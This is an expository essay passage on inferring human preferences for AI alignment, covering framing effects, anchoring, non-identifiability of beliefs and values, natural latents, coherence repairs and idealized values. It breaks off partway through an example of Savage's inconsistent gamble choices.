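Wording can also be evidence. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, point out that a listener can learn different things from two logically equivalent descriptions, because speakers do not choose between them at random. They call descriptions "information equivalent" only if the listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice.

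Suppose a new medical treatment is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Doctors quote its survival rate 80% of the time if it is better and 40% of the time if it is worse. The rest of the time, they quote its death rate. A patient who hears that 85% survive should raise their probability that the treatment is better from 1/2 to 2/3, while one who hears that 15% die should lower it to 1/4. Both patients can have the same values and world-model, and both are right to respond to the wording if they are choosing between the two treatments.

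People do choose their words this way. In one of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, participants poured water from a full cup into an empty one until each was half full. They were more likely to hand over the cup that had started full when the experimenter asked for "a half-empty cup" than when the experimenter asked for "a half-full cup".

In *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) tested whether such inferences can produce a framing effect. People rated a basketball player as more valuable when told he "made 40% of shots" than when told he "missed 60%". A second group guessed how well a typical player shoots, and guessed lower after reading "made". A third group read the player's full record, with both percentages, along with a guess from someone in the second group. They rated the player higher when the guess came from someone who had read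 "made", although the record they read was the same in both cases. People who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller effect, presumably because they already knew what was typical, but their knowledge didn't reduce the effect in a medical example.

This is good evidence for the explanation in simple cases, where people judge one thing by one number. The disease problem is different because both programmes are described in the same frame. Leaked information could explain the result only if a speaker who talks about saving lives were hinting that the certain programme is better than the gamble, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established this.

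A related proposal is that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". For someone who cares only about the number of survivors, the certain programme is then better than the gamble in the first version and worse in the second. But framing effects also appear in bets about money, which McKenzie and colleagues doubt people read this way. The proposal also doesn't easily explain the effect that remains when both options are described in full.

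### Two descriptions, two sets of reasons

José Luis Bermúdez accepts that people sometimes value one outcome differently under two descriptions, and argues that this can be rational. His main example in *Against extensionality* (Bermúdez, 2022) is Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter before the goddess Artemis will let his fleet sail. Agamemnon would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships and people, and would rather fail them than murder his daughter. Yet he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

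If *o* is the act, *F*₁ and *F*₂ are two ways of framing it, and A is the alternative, Agamemnon prefers *F*₁(*o*) to A and A to *F*₂(*o*). Bermúdez calls such preferences "quasi-cyclical". He argues that people always choose between outcomes framed in some way, and that each frame brings out reasons that another obscures. Someone who tries to take all the reasons into account may end up with preferences like Agamemnon's, and Bermúdez thinks these preferences are rational because the process that produces them is rational.

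An obvious objection is that both sets of reasons apply to the act however Agamemnon describes it, since it both obeys the goddess and kills his daughter. A utility function could take both facts as inputs and give the act a single value, so he may be conflicted only because he hasn't decided how much each fact matters. Bermúdez replies that in difficult cases people cannot combine their frames into a larger one. That may be true, but difficulty in reaching a single value doesn't show that the act deserves two.

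The same objection applies to his account of self-control. He describes someone who prefers a temptation to a long-term reward but prefers "having successfully resisted" to the temptation, although the reward and the successful resistance are the same outcome. He suggests that resisting may be worth more because it is a sign that the person will resist again. But if so, it is still a sign of that when the person thinks only about the reward.

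McKenzie and colleagues offer a more modest account, in which people's preferences are incomplete. Someone might value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20, with no exact price above which they would refuse to buy it. This is different from being indifferent. If Ana were exactly indifferent between two jobs, an extra $10 a year for one would make her choose it, but if her preferences are incomplete, it may not. Her choice could then depend on how the jobs are described, without either choice being a mistake.

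Bermúdez regards the disease problem as a simple case of priming, in which people don't notice that the options are the same. But people could also have incomplete preferences about it. Someone may want to guarantee that some people survive and also to keep a chance that everyone does, without having settled which matters more. Both considerations depend on the programmes themselves, so an AI could represent them accurately. It would still have no ranking of the two programmes, even if it judged welfare only by choices that agree across frames.

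Kahneman and Tversky later wrote that people who contradict themselves on this problem still want to be consistent, but they offered no data. In a 1993 study by Deborah Frisch, 69% of the people who showed the effect in one experiment, and 47% in another, said that the two versions should get the same answer. McKenzie and colleagues asked participants how reasonable it was to answer differently, on a scale from −3 to 3. Those who had shown the effect averaged 1.3, and the others 0.1. Reading arguments for and against consistency made almost no difference. These results suggest that many people don't knowingly endorse description invariance.

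### Preferences made up on the spot

People usually answer even when they have no settled preference, and their answer then depends on how they are asked. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that people often choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one.

Suppose Ana prefers a safe bet to a long shot, but would buy or sell the safe bet for $6 and the long shot for $8. If she starts with the safe bet, a trader can buy it from her for $6, sell her the long shot for $8, and then swap it for the safe bet, which she prefers. She ends up with her original bet and $2 less. As with the Dutch book, she could refuse to trade. But her choices and prices cannot both come from one fixed ranking of the bets unless choosing or pricing distorts that ranking. Tversky and Kahneman attribute the mismatch to the prices, which they think are prone to anchoring, meaning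 that people's estimates tend to stay close to the first number they consider.

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various goods for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with higher digits offered considerably more, but almost everyone still offered more for the better of two similar products. The digits acted as an anchor that affected the general level of the prices, and each student then priced the other goods to match.

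These results show that we can't safely infer a stored utility function from consistent choices. An AI that watched one of these students shop for an afternoon could find a utility function that fitted every purchase, but it would have found a different one if the student had started with a different number. Before the experiment, the student had only an ordering of the goods and perhaps a very rough idea of what each was worth. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that sticking to an arbitrary first answer is useful because it protects people from the kind of costly inconsistency that Ana's trader exploits.

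Anchors may matter less when people spend their own money. Brzozowicz and Krawczyk (2022), in *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical*, compared hypothetical questions with a procedure in which people might have to buy the goods and it was in their interest to answer honestly. Arbitrary anchors substantially changed only the hypothetical answers. Brzozowicz and Krawczyk suggest that people with nothing at stake make too little effort to move away from the anchor. However, their result conflicts with that of Ariely and colleagues, whose students were influenced by anchors even though they could also end up buying the goods.

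### Do people discover their preferences?

The economist Charles Plott proposed in the 1990s that people have stable preferences but have to discover them. Their first choices in an unfamiliar situation may be impulsive or confused, but their choices become more consistent with practice and real incentives. On this view, framing and anchoring effects result from inexperience with the choice.

Much of the evidence concerns the endowment effect, people's tendency to want more for something they own than they would pay to get it. *Consumption experience, choice experience and the endowment effect* describes a theory in which the effect comes partly from people's uncertainty about their own tastes. If Ana has a bottle of one wine and doesn't know whether she would like another, keeping hers may seem safer. Once she has tasted both, the effect should weaken. In experiments at sports-card markets,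 John List found that experienced dealers readily swapped an item he had given them for another of similar value, while less experienced people mostly kept theirs.

Real incentives and expertise do not always prevent framing effects, though. Most people chose the worse pair of bets even when they might be paid, and Tversky and Kahneman found the reversal in the disease problem among physicians as well as students.

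Even when preferences become stable, experience may have created them instead of revealing them. *Does choice change preferences?* notes that past consumption could affect later choices because people form habits or because they learn what they like. If Ana drinks one wine for a year and then always chooses it, both explanations fit. Only the learning explanation means that an AI could have been right about her preference before she was. Any search for a preference beneath the error must also identify which choices are mistakes, and this is difficult. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods of identifying mistakes in risky choices and found that they picked out different choices.

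People most plausibly discover their preferences when they experience the results of their choices, as they do with wine. The disease problem offers little such experience. A health official who makes many such decisions will learn how many people survived each time, but cannot learn from those numbers whether saving 200 people for certain is worth more than a one-in-three chance of saving all 600.

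## If many models fit a person equally well, what do they share?

Sometimes several models fit a person's behaviour equally well, and they can differ in both the beliefs and the values they assign to that person. Suppose Ana takes an umbrella whenever she goes out. She might think rain is 80% likely and rate the discomfort of getting wet at 5, or think rain is 40% likely and rate it at 10. In both cases, the expected discomfort of going without the umbrella is 4, so she will take it if she rates the discomfort of carrying it at 3.

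A bet can't separate the two accounts unless we know how much money matters to Ana in each kind of weather. If it matters equally in both, she should pay up to 80 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains when she gives rain an 80% chance, and up to 40 cents when she gives it a 40% chance. But if everything matters six times as much to her on a rainy day as on a dry one, she will pay up to 80 cents even though she gives rain only a 40% chance.

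| | 80% account | 40% account |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of getting wet | 5 | 10 |
| Expected cost of leaving the umbrella | 4 | 4 |
| Cost of carrying the umbrella on a rainy day | 3 | 6 |
| Cost of carrying the umbrella on a dry day | 3 | 1 |
| Expected cost of carrying the umbrella | 3 | 3 |

The trick works for any beliefs that give every state of the world a nonzero probability. Suppose state *s* has probability *p*(*s*) in one account and *q*(*s*) in a rival account. If the rival account multiplies the first account's utilities in each state by *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*), every option has the same expected utility in both.

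This is compatible with Savage's theorem, which derives a utility function and a single probability distribution from a person's choices. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) explains that the distribution is unique only if we assume that each outcome has the same utility in every state. Savage's axioms do not guarantee this, because the 40% and 80% accounts predict exactly the same choices and so satisfy the same axioms. In one of the paper's examples, the exchange rate between two currencies depends on an event. The person's choices seem to give the event a probability of 1/2 if we count prizes in one currency and 1/3 in the other.

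We could ask Ana how likely she thinks rain is, if we trust her answer. Her choices can also help if they affect whether she gets rain. Suppose she can spend the day in either of two towns. On the 80% account, she gives rain an 80% chance in one town and a 50% chance in the other. The utilities of the 40% account could match all her choices only if the second town had a 25% chance of rain and a 150% chance of dry weather, which is impossible. But people cannot influence everything they care about. Baccelli also argues that choices can reveal more about the beliefs of people who do not maximize expected utility, so the problem is worst for agents as orderly as Wentworth's.

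### Planners and rewards

If Ana may also be irrational, her behaviour reveals even less about what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an AI that is given a person's policy π, which is what the person would do in every situation. They treat the policy as the result of a reward function *R*, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, the process, rational or not, that turns the reward function into behaviour. The AI has to find *p* and *R* from π, using only the fact that *p*(*R*) = π.

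The first theorem in "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" is that any reward function fits any policy, because some planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. This could harm the person the AI is trying to help, because whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits the person makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

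Three pairs fit every policy, including Ana's:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Produces her behaviour whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she least wants |

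When many hypotheses fit the data, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for Ana's policy is a million bits long. The program for a pair that fits her can't be much shorter, because running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. But each pair in the table needs only the policy's program and a short instruction, such as "give 1 to whatever the policy does", so all three are about as simple as a pair that fits her can be.

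A realistic account of Ana would also have to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they are. For example, it would have to specify how strongly an arbitrary anchor, such as the digits of a social security number, affects her offers for each of chocolate and wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this detail makes the realistic pair more complex than the three in the table, but they do not prove it.

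Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity is not enough to identify what Ana wants. For any pair (*p*, *R*) that fits her, the pair (−*p*, −*R*) fits too, where −*p* reverses the sign of the reward before planning. Reversing two signs takes very few bits, so an AI that found the realistic pair would have almost equal reason to believe that Ana wants the opposite. We could avoid this by choosing a programming language in which a single character stands for the right pair, but we would have to know the right pair first.

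More observation doesn't help either, because the AI already knows everything Ana would do, including what she would say. To believe her when she says she hates getting wet, the AI still has to assume that people are usually right about such things. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative". People often agree about what others want, so they must share many of these assumptions. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give examples: someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and moral values take priority over tastes. They think a full list would be far too long to write by hand. Letting Ana decide which of her choices are mistakes doesn't avoid the problem, because such judgements vary between cultures and even with the order of questions, according to evidence Armstrong and Mindermann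 cite.

### A third unknown

In Armstrong and Mindermann's set-up, the reward function scores situations in the real world, and a person's false beliefs are part of the planner. But if a person's values are about variables in their world-model, we have to separate the model from the planner. If *W* is the world-model, the policy is *p*(*W*, *R*), and the AI has to find *W* as well as *p* and *R*. The umbrella example shows that a change in *W* can be offset by a change in *R*, leaving the policy the same, even if *p* is perfectly rational. The choice of *W* also limits what *R* can be about, since nobody can value pleasing their ancestors' ghosts unless their model contains ghosts.

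There are even more possibilities if *W* consists of conflicting sub-models. Suppose Ana takes her umbrella when the radio announces a 30% chance of rain and leaves it at home when the radio announces a 70% chance of dry weather. The two phrases might activate sub-models that disagree about how likely rain is. Or she might mind getting wet more when someone has just mentioned rain. Or she might have a settled view of both how likely rain is and how much she minds getting wet, but act on the last word she heard. A better forecast would help her in the first case but might make no difference in the others.

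### Assumptions about bias and belief

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) is an early attempt to infer beliefs, values and biases together. Its program allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which people divide the value of something *d* days away by 1 + *kd*. If *k* is 1, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 today, so the person would rather have $100 now. The same person would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but will change their mind when the thirtieth day comes. "Naive" people don't foresee such changes of mind, while "sophisticated" people do.

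The program infers which combinations of beliefs, values and biases would make a person's route to lunch likely. If someone heads for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way, they may have given in to a temptation they didn't foresee. If they take a longer route to the café, they may be avoiding the doughnuts, or they may have set out for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

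In one test, a person went to the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The program gave a 59% probability that they preferred the café, whereas a version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that they preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as random. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café, which is hardly distinguishable from an even split. Even a larger majority would have shown only that people share the program's assumptions about temptation. Someone who thinks doughnut buyers know what they want could explain the trips differently.

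Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, concentrate on false beliefs. They consider a person who rates an AI system's work without fully understanding it. In their model, the person forms a belief about how strongly the work has each of several features, and the rating is

rating = Σ (believed strength of the feature) · (value of the feature)

If we know what the person believed about each piece of work, we can solve these equations for the values. We can then apply the values to the features that the work really has.

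One of their examples is computer code. In a simplified version, all that matters is whether the code is valid and whether it has a security flaw. Suppose an evaluator misses the flaw in a valid program and rates the program 3. An AI can infer that validity is worth 3, but a flaw could still have any value, so the AI could conclude that flaws are good. If the evaluator then notices a flaw in another valid program and rates that program −4, the AI can infer that a flaw is worth −7 and that the first program also deserves −4.

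People can therefore be wrong about particular cases and still reveal their values, if we know how they are wrong. Lang and Forré also state that the ratings are enough exactly when any change to the values that would alter the true worth of a possible piece of work would also alter at least one rating.

However, we have to get the person's beliefs from somewhere. Lang and Forré point out that a model with a single feature, "goodness", fits any ratings, but to use it we would already have to know how good each piece of work is. They show that we can substitute another model for the person's own if it meets two requirements. It must be able to express every combination of ratings and true worth that the person's model can, and under the substitute, the ratings must still determine the true worth of every possible piece of work. They suggest building one from the internal representations of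 a language model, perhaps after telling it to think like a typical human evaluator, but they call this proposal preliminary.

Their method could tolerate some incoherence. If an evaluator forms different beliefs about the same program under two descriptions, we can treat the descriptions as separate things to rate. But this requires the features to have the same values under both descriptions, and according to some explanations of framing effects, they don't.

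### Predicting choices with Centaur

Evans and colleagues note that a program could predict the behaviour of someone who smokes every day and wishes to quit, yet fail to identify what that person values. This matters more now that AI can predict people's choices well. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 trained further on 10.7 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialized psychological models did in all but one experiment. Its average score corresponds to assigning a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 57% for the specialized models. It also made useful predictions about kinds of task not in its training data,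 such as logical reasoning.

Two very different models can predict the same choices about equally well. In one experiment, people chose between two products, each rated by four experts. Binz and colleagues found a simple rule that combines the number of positive ratings with extra weight for the more reliable experts. On a measure of misfit where lower is better, the rule scored 71.7 and Centaur, a model with 70 billion parameters, scored 72.5. We can't tell from either model whether someone who follows the best expert distrusts the other three or just wants to save effort.

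Critics doubt that Centaur is a model of the mind. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from four tasks, or replaced them with a command to always choose J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialized models in all four. In two of the tasks, it did so even when Liu and Ding deleted everything except the sequence of choices. Its predictions were better with the original text, so it does use the task description. But if it can outperform the specialized models without information about what people were trying to achieve, its success is weak evidence that it represents their goals.

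In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) object that the same method could model almost any regular data, even if it came from people whose memories became easier to recall over time. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur predicts an artificial agent's responses poorly, but this shows only that it learned from human data. Musslick (2025) adds that the behaviour Centaur generates on its own differs systematically from people's, although Binz and colleagues found a good match in the three experiments they simulated.

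Even a perfect Centaur would not separate beliefs from values. It would give us a person's policy, which is what the AI in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument has from the start. We would still need to decide which choices are mistakes. For example, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) discusses a task in which people can learn by planning ahead or by repeating choices that were rewarded, and counts any reliance on the simpler strategy as an error. Relying on it is an error if people only want to earn as much as possible, but some may prefer to think less.

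Gorman and Armstrong simulated a video service to show how much this can matter. One recommender used each user's preferences and weaknesses to choose the video they were most likely to finish. Users finished 77% of its choices, but would have been better off doing something else. Another recommender chose the videos that best matched users' preferences. Users finished only 46% of these, but were better off for watching them.

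### Natural latents

Rival models may still have some variables in common. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. They call a latent variable "natural" if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know its value, *X*₁ tells us nothing more about *X*₂.
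- Redundancy: we can work out its value from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.

For example, when a gas in a closed container has settled to an even temperature, we can estimate that temperature very precisely from either of two well-separated regions, so the temperature meets the redundancy condition. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about the motions of the molecules in one region from the exact motions of those in the other, so it also meets the mediation condition.

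Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent variable is natural, we can calculate its value from Bob's latent variables, whatever they are, as long as they account for all the dependence between *X*₁ and *X*₂. Even if Bob has no concept of temperature, his description of the gas must contain enough information to determine it.

The proof is easiest to follow if we can read the temperature exactly from either region. Once we fix the values of Bob's latent variables, the two regions are independent, so their temperature readings are too. But the two readings are always equal, and independent quantities that are always equal cannot vary. Fixing Bob's latent variables therefore also fixes the temperature.

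No other kind of latent variable gives Alice this guarantee. Bob can use *X*₁ itself as his latent variable, because *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent once *X*₁ is known. If Alice's variable must be calculable from whatever Bob uses, it must be calculable from *X*₁ alone. By the same argument, it must be calculable from *X*₂ alone, so it is redundant.

The theorem still holds approximately if its conditions do. In Ana's original model, her friend sends a cheerful message 80% of the time when happy and 40% of the time when unhappy, so a single message reveals too little for redundancy. But suppose the friend is either happy all year or unhappy all year, and the messages otherwise vary independently. If Ana reads 25 messages and concludes that her friend is happy when at least 16 are cheerful, she will be wrong less than 2% of the time. With 25 messages from spring and 25 from autumn, she can almost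 certainly tell from either batch whether her friend is happy, so her friend's happiness is close to a natural latent.

Even so, the theorem covers only the patterns in the messages. Someone else might explain the same messages by whether the friend has a cheerful writing style. If that variable also meets the two conditions, it must match Ana's variable almost perfectly. But the two variables might stop matching if somebody intervened. For example, an AI could teach the friend to write more cheerfully without making them any happier.

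### Sub-models of one person

Wentworth and Lorell write about separate agents, such as a human and an AI, so applying their theorem to two sub-models of one person goes beyond their paper. The mathematics allows both models to belong to the same person, but each sub-model must be coherent on its own.

Suppose someone explains illness by infection at the clinic and by witchcraft at a funeral, and both sub-models make the same predictions about a patient's symptoms in the morning and in the evening. We can tell the severity of the illness from either set of symptoms, and severity accounts for any connection between the two sets. Severity is then a natural latent, so it must be calculable from the infection variables alone and from the curse variables alone. If the person wants the patient to get well, an AI can treat this as a wish about severity without choosing between the two explanations.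 But the witchcraft sub-model may also include who sent the curse, and the theorem does not guarantee that the infection sub-model contains anything corresponding to that.

The guarantee also fails where the sub-models make different predictions, for example if only one of them predicts that a healer's ritual will bring down a fever. The sub-models don't have to agree about everything, so an AI could look for parts of the world where they agree. But many of the conflicts that cast doubt on a single world-model are conflicts between predictions. For example, the people in the wormhole maze looked for the same cactus in different places depending on where they started.

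The two accounts of Ana's umbrella also differ in this way, since 80% and 40% are different predictions about whether the streets will be wet. They still share a variable, because both imply that two neighbouring streets will be either both wet or both dry. The exact version of the proof requires only this agreement and mediation. But sharing the variable "rain" does not determine how likely Ana thinks rain is or how much she minds getting wet.

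Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents do not always exist, and many things people value may not qualify. If someone shows their misery only at home, their colleagues cannot infer it, so it fails the redundancy condition. If depression is only a network of symptoms that cause one another, it may fail the mediation condition. Loyalty may be harder still, because a friend might show it only once, in a crisis, so no one could infer it from a second occasion.

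## What would it take to idealize a person's model into a coherent one?

When a person's sub-models make conflicting predictions, an AI could try to correct the conflict through idealization, which means replacing the person's actual beliefs or values with those they would have under better conditions of reasoning. For example, suppose Ana gives a 70% chance that her friend is happy and a 50% chance that her friend is not. These numbers should add up to 100%, and there are several ways to make them do so.

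| Repair | Happy | Not happy |
|---|---|---|
| Take the nearest coherent pair by squared distance | 60% | 40% |
| Divide both numbers by their total | 58.3% | 41.7% |
| Trust the first answer | 70% | 30% |
| Trust the second answer | 50% | 50% |

Ana has a good reason to repair her probabilities somehow. The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, penalizes each probability by its squared distance from the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. If the friend is happy, Ana's total penalty is (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.5)², or 0.34. If the friend is unhappy, it is 0.74. Changing her probabilities to 60% and 40% would lower the penalty in both cases, to 0.32 and 0.72.

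Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that such an improvement always exists. For any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a lower penalty whatever happens, and no set has a lower penalty than a coherent one in every case. A graph of Ana's two probabilities shows why. The two possible truths are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), the coherent pairs lie on the straight line between them, and Ana's pair lies off the line. The shortest path from her pair to the line meets it at a right angle, at (0.6, 0.4). By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance to either truth is therefore 0.02 smaller from (0.6, 0.4) than from her pair.

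The result holds for any continuous penalty that is "proper", meaning that people expect the lowest penalty when they report the probabilities they actually hold. Plain distance is not proper, because someone who thinks an event is 60% likely expects a penalty of 0.48 if they report 60%, but only 0.47 if they report 65%. Under it, no coherent pair has a lower penalty than Ana's in both cases, because her two possible penalties, 0.8 and 1.2, add up to 2, and so do the two possible penalties for any coherent pair.

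But the theorem does not determine which repair is Ana's own. Under the Brier score, any chance of happiness between about 58.8% and 60.8% beats her original answers whether her friend is happy or unhappy. Dividing by the total gives 58.3%, just below that range. Keeping her first answer and changing the second to match would score worse than her original pair if her friend is unhappy, but the result is coherent, so no other pair of answers beats it in both cases.

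The nearest coherent pair also depends on the penalty. If Ana had said 99% and 50%, the Brier score would give a 74.5% chance of happiness, while a logarithmic penalty, which is much harsher on confident mistakes, would give about 91%. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) restates the result for penalties that add up a separate score for each claim, and we could give those scores different weights. If the claim that the friend is happy counted three times as much as its negation, the nearest pair to 70% and 50% would be 65% and 35%.

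To choose among these repairs, we would need to know how Ana reached her answers. If she based the 70% on months of messages and said 50% because she had no idea what to say, the 70% is a better guide to what she believes. The theorem also takes the list of claims as given. If someone has incoherent beliefs about whether an ancestor's ghost is pleased, the repair changes the probabilities but leaves in place the assumption that the ghost exists. Finally, the theorem requires a truth from which to measure distance, and there may be none when preferences conflict.

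### Reflection and full information

Philosophers have usually tried to resolve conflicts of value through reflection. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a method in which people compare their judgements about particular cases with general principles. When the two conflict, they revise whichever they trust less, and they continue until their judgements and principles fit together. He called the result reflective equilibrium.

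*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives an example of such a conflict. Giovanni thinks it would be wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit. He also thinks it is fine to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. He can't consistently keep all three views. If he had to drop one, he would drop the last, but someone else might drop the second and stop buying expensive suits. As with Ana's two probabilities, consistency requires a change but doesn't determine which one.

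Other philosophers, such as Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, have proposed full-information accounts. On these accounts, what is good for a person is roughly what they would want, or would want for their actual self, if they knew all the relevant facts and could imagine them vividly. This works well for simple mistakes. In Carlsmith's example, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot with no feelings. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about its happiness, and none of his other values would have to change.

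David Sobel objected in 1994 that nobody could have all the information they would need to compare whole lives. They would have to know what each life is like from the inside, but experience of one life can make it impossible to appreciate another. His examples include an Amish person who doesn't know what else society has to offer. Someone who remembers many other lives could not experience that life as the Amish person does. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that what people can appreciate depends on their character and concerns, so there may be no single point of view from which to compare every life. If someone changed enough to appreciate every life, we might doubt that their wishes still had any authority over what is good for the original person.

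Carlsmith illustrates this doubt with a fully informed version of himself whose brain is the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with tiny machines that reflect light in patterns he can't understand, and it tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a dreadful mistake. He can't tell whether it has discovered something precious or has stopped caring about what he cares about.

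In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, applied idealization to AI by proposing that an AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". In *The Pointers Problem*, Demski summarizes this as what people would think if they were somewhat smarter, knew somewhat more and had grown up longer together. Yudkowsky's simplest case is someone who chooses box A because they think it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. In one sense, that person wants box B. The proposal also includes what people would want if they were more like the people they wish they were, which goes well beyond correcting factual mistakes. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and he recognized that even one person's extrapolated wishes might be unpredictable or contradictory.

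### The argument from path dependence

Carlsmith's essay contains an argument that none of these methods has to lead to a single idealized model. Applied to a person's world-model and values, it goes roughly like this:

1. When a person's beliefs or values conflict, the facts and the rules of consistency may not determine which to give up, so the person has to decide by reflecting.
2. What they decide depends on what they believe and care about at the time, and therefore on what they have already read, experienced and concluded.
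3. The same person could therefore arrive at different coherent models by learning the same things in different orders.
4. To call one of these models the idealized one, we need a standard for choosing between the orders.
5. The facts do not provide this standard, the person's present attitudes may conflict about it, and their idealized attitudes depend on the order we choose.

The argument assumes that a person has no settled values for reflection to uncover. Carlsmith contrasts people with a robot whose goal is written in one place in its program, so we could make the robot more intelligent and check that its goal had stayed the same. If people's values were also written in one place, we could read them without idealizing the person, but he assumes they aren't. Someone who thinks a coherent model underlies people's noisy answers could reject this assumption, at least for beliefs.

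The order in which Giovanni considers his three views can determine which ones he keeps. Suppose he considers them one at a time and rejects any that conflicts with those he has already accepted. Any two of them are consistent, so he will reject whichever he considers last. Depending on the order, he may condemn buying expensive suits, see a moral difference between near and distant children, or conclude that letting the nearby child drown is permissible. A coherent Bayesian agent would reach the same probabilities regardless of the order in which it received the same evidence. People's path dependence can therefore come from the incoherence that idealization is supposed to remove.

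We have only limited evidence of how much order matters in this way for real people. Carlsmith gives the everyday example of someone who starts reading Seneca and spending time with libertarians because of a new partner. In the anchoring experiment with social security digits, students arrived at consistent prices that depended on the first number they considered. But those were quick judgements about consumer goods, and long reflection might remove such effects.

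Finding a standard is more clearly a problem. Full information can't be the standard for choosing between the orders, because the person learns everything in all of them. Carlsmith considers the idea that people should reflect on values using the rules of reasoning that work in subjects with checkable answers, such as physics. But those rules are good because they lead to the truth, and on the view Carlsmith is examining, there is no independent truth about values. Even if scientists are right to prefer simple theories because the truth is often simple, it doesn't follow that people should have simple values.

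Using the person's present attitudes to guide the idealization, as Yudkowsky's proposal partly does, has other difficulties. An altruist may know that reading a certain novel would turn them into an egoist, and be unsure whether their idealized self should read it. It is also unclear why desires about one's own desires should take priority over other desires. Harriet, in Carlsmith's example, wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't want this, but both are her desires. And if a person's present attitudes determine how they should be idealized, they can never be wrong about that.

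Asking which method the idealized person would choose is circular, because we need a method to determine who that person is. Requiring that a method produce a person who approves of it doesn't help much, because successful brainwashing could also meet that requirement.

Different orders of reflection may lead to the same result, in which case the order would not matter. Carlsmith treats this as a hope. Even without it, the possible idealized versions of a person may agree on a good deal. For example, he doubts that many of his would want to eat as many bricks as possible. A reader of the essay proposed idealizing in small steps, each approved at the previous step, starting with obvious improvements such as removing the risk of extinction. The reader conceded that different ways of doing this could balance an incoherent person's desires differently.

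Carlsmith concludes that people's idealized selves can at most advise them, and that people have to create some of their values by choosing. If he is right, an AI could act on what a person's idealized selves agree about, but it could not discover the person's other values in advance, because the person has not yet chosen them.

### Joe in the cafeteria

Economists have a similar dispute about more ordinary choices. In one field experiment, workers choosing a free snack for the following week were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, even though the time of choosing didn't affect when they would receive it. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the "nudge", would judge such decisions by what people would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.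 *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) calls this approach "preference purification" and argues that a person's preferences may still vary with context after errors of reasoning are removed.

Infante and colleagues' main example adapts a cafeteria from Thaler and Sunstein's work. Joe chooses cake when the cake is at the front of the counter, and fruit when the fruit is. They imagine SuperReasoner, who is like Joe except that he has perfect information, memory, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how the cake would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. But this knowledge may not determine whether health or enjoyment matters more, and he feels the same inclination as Joe towards whatever is at the front. If he follows that inclination, he violates no principle of sound reasoning, so his choices can depend on the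 display as Joe's do.

If we insisted that a rational person must rank all the options, SuperReasoner would have to fill the gap by making up a preference, perhaps arbitrarily. That would give us no reason to think Joe had this preference all along.

Leonard Savage's treatment of his own inconsistent choices illustrates the problem. He considered two choices between gambles:

- $500,000 for certain, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing
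- an 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000

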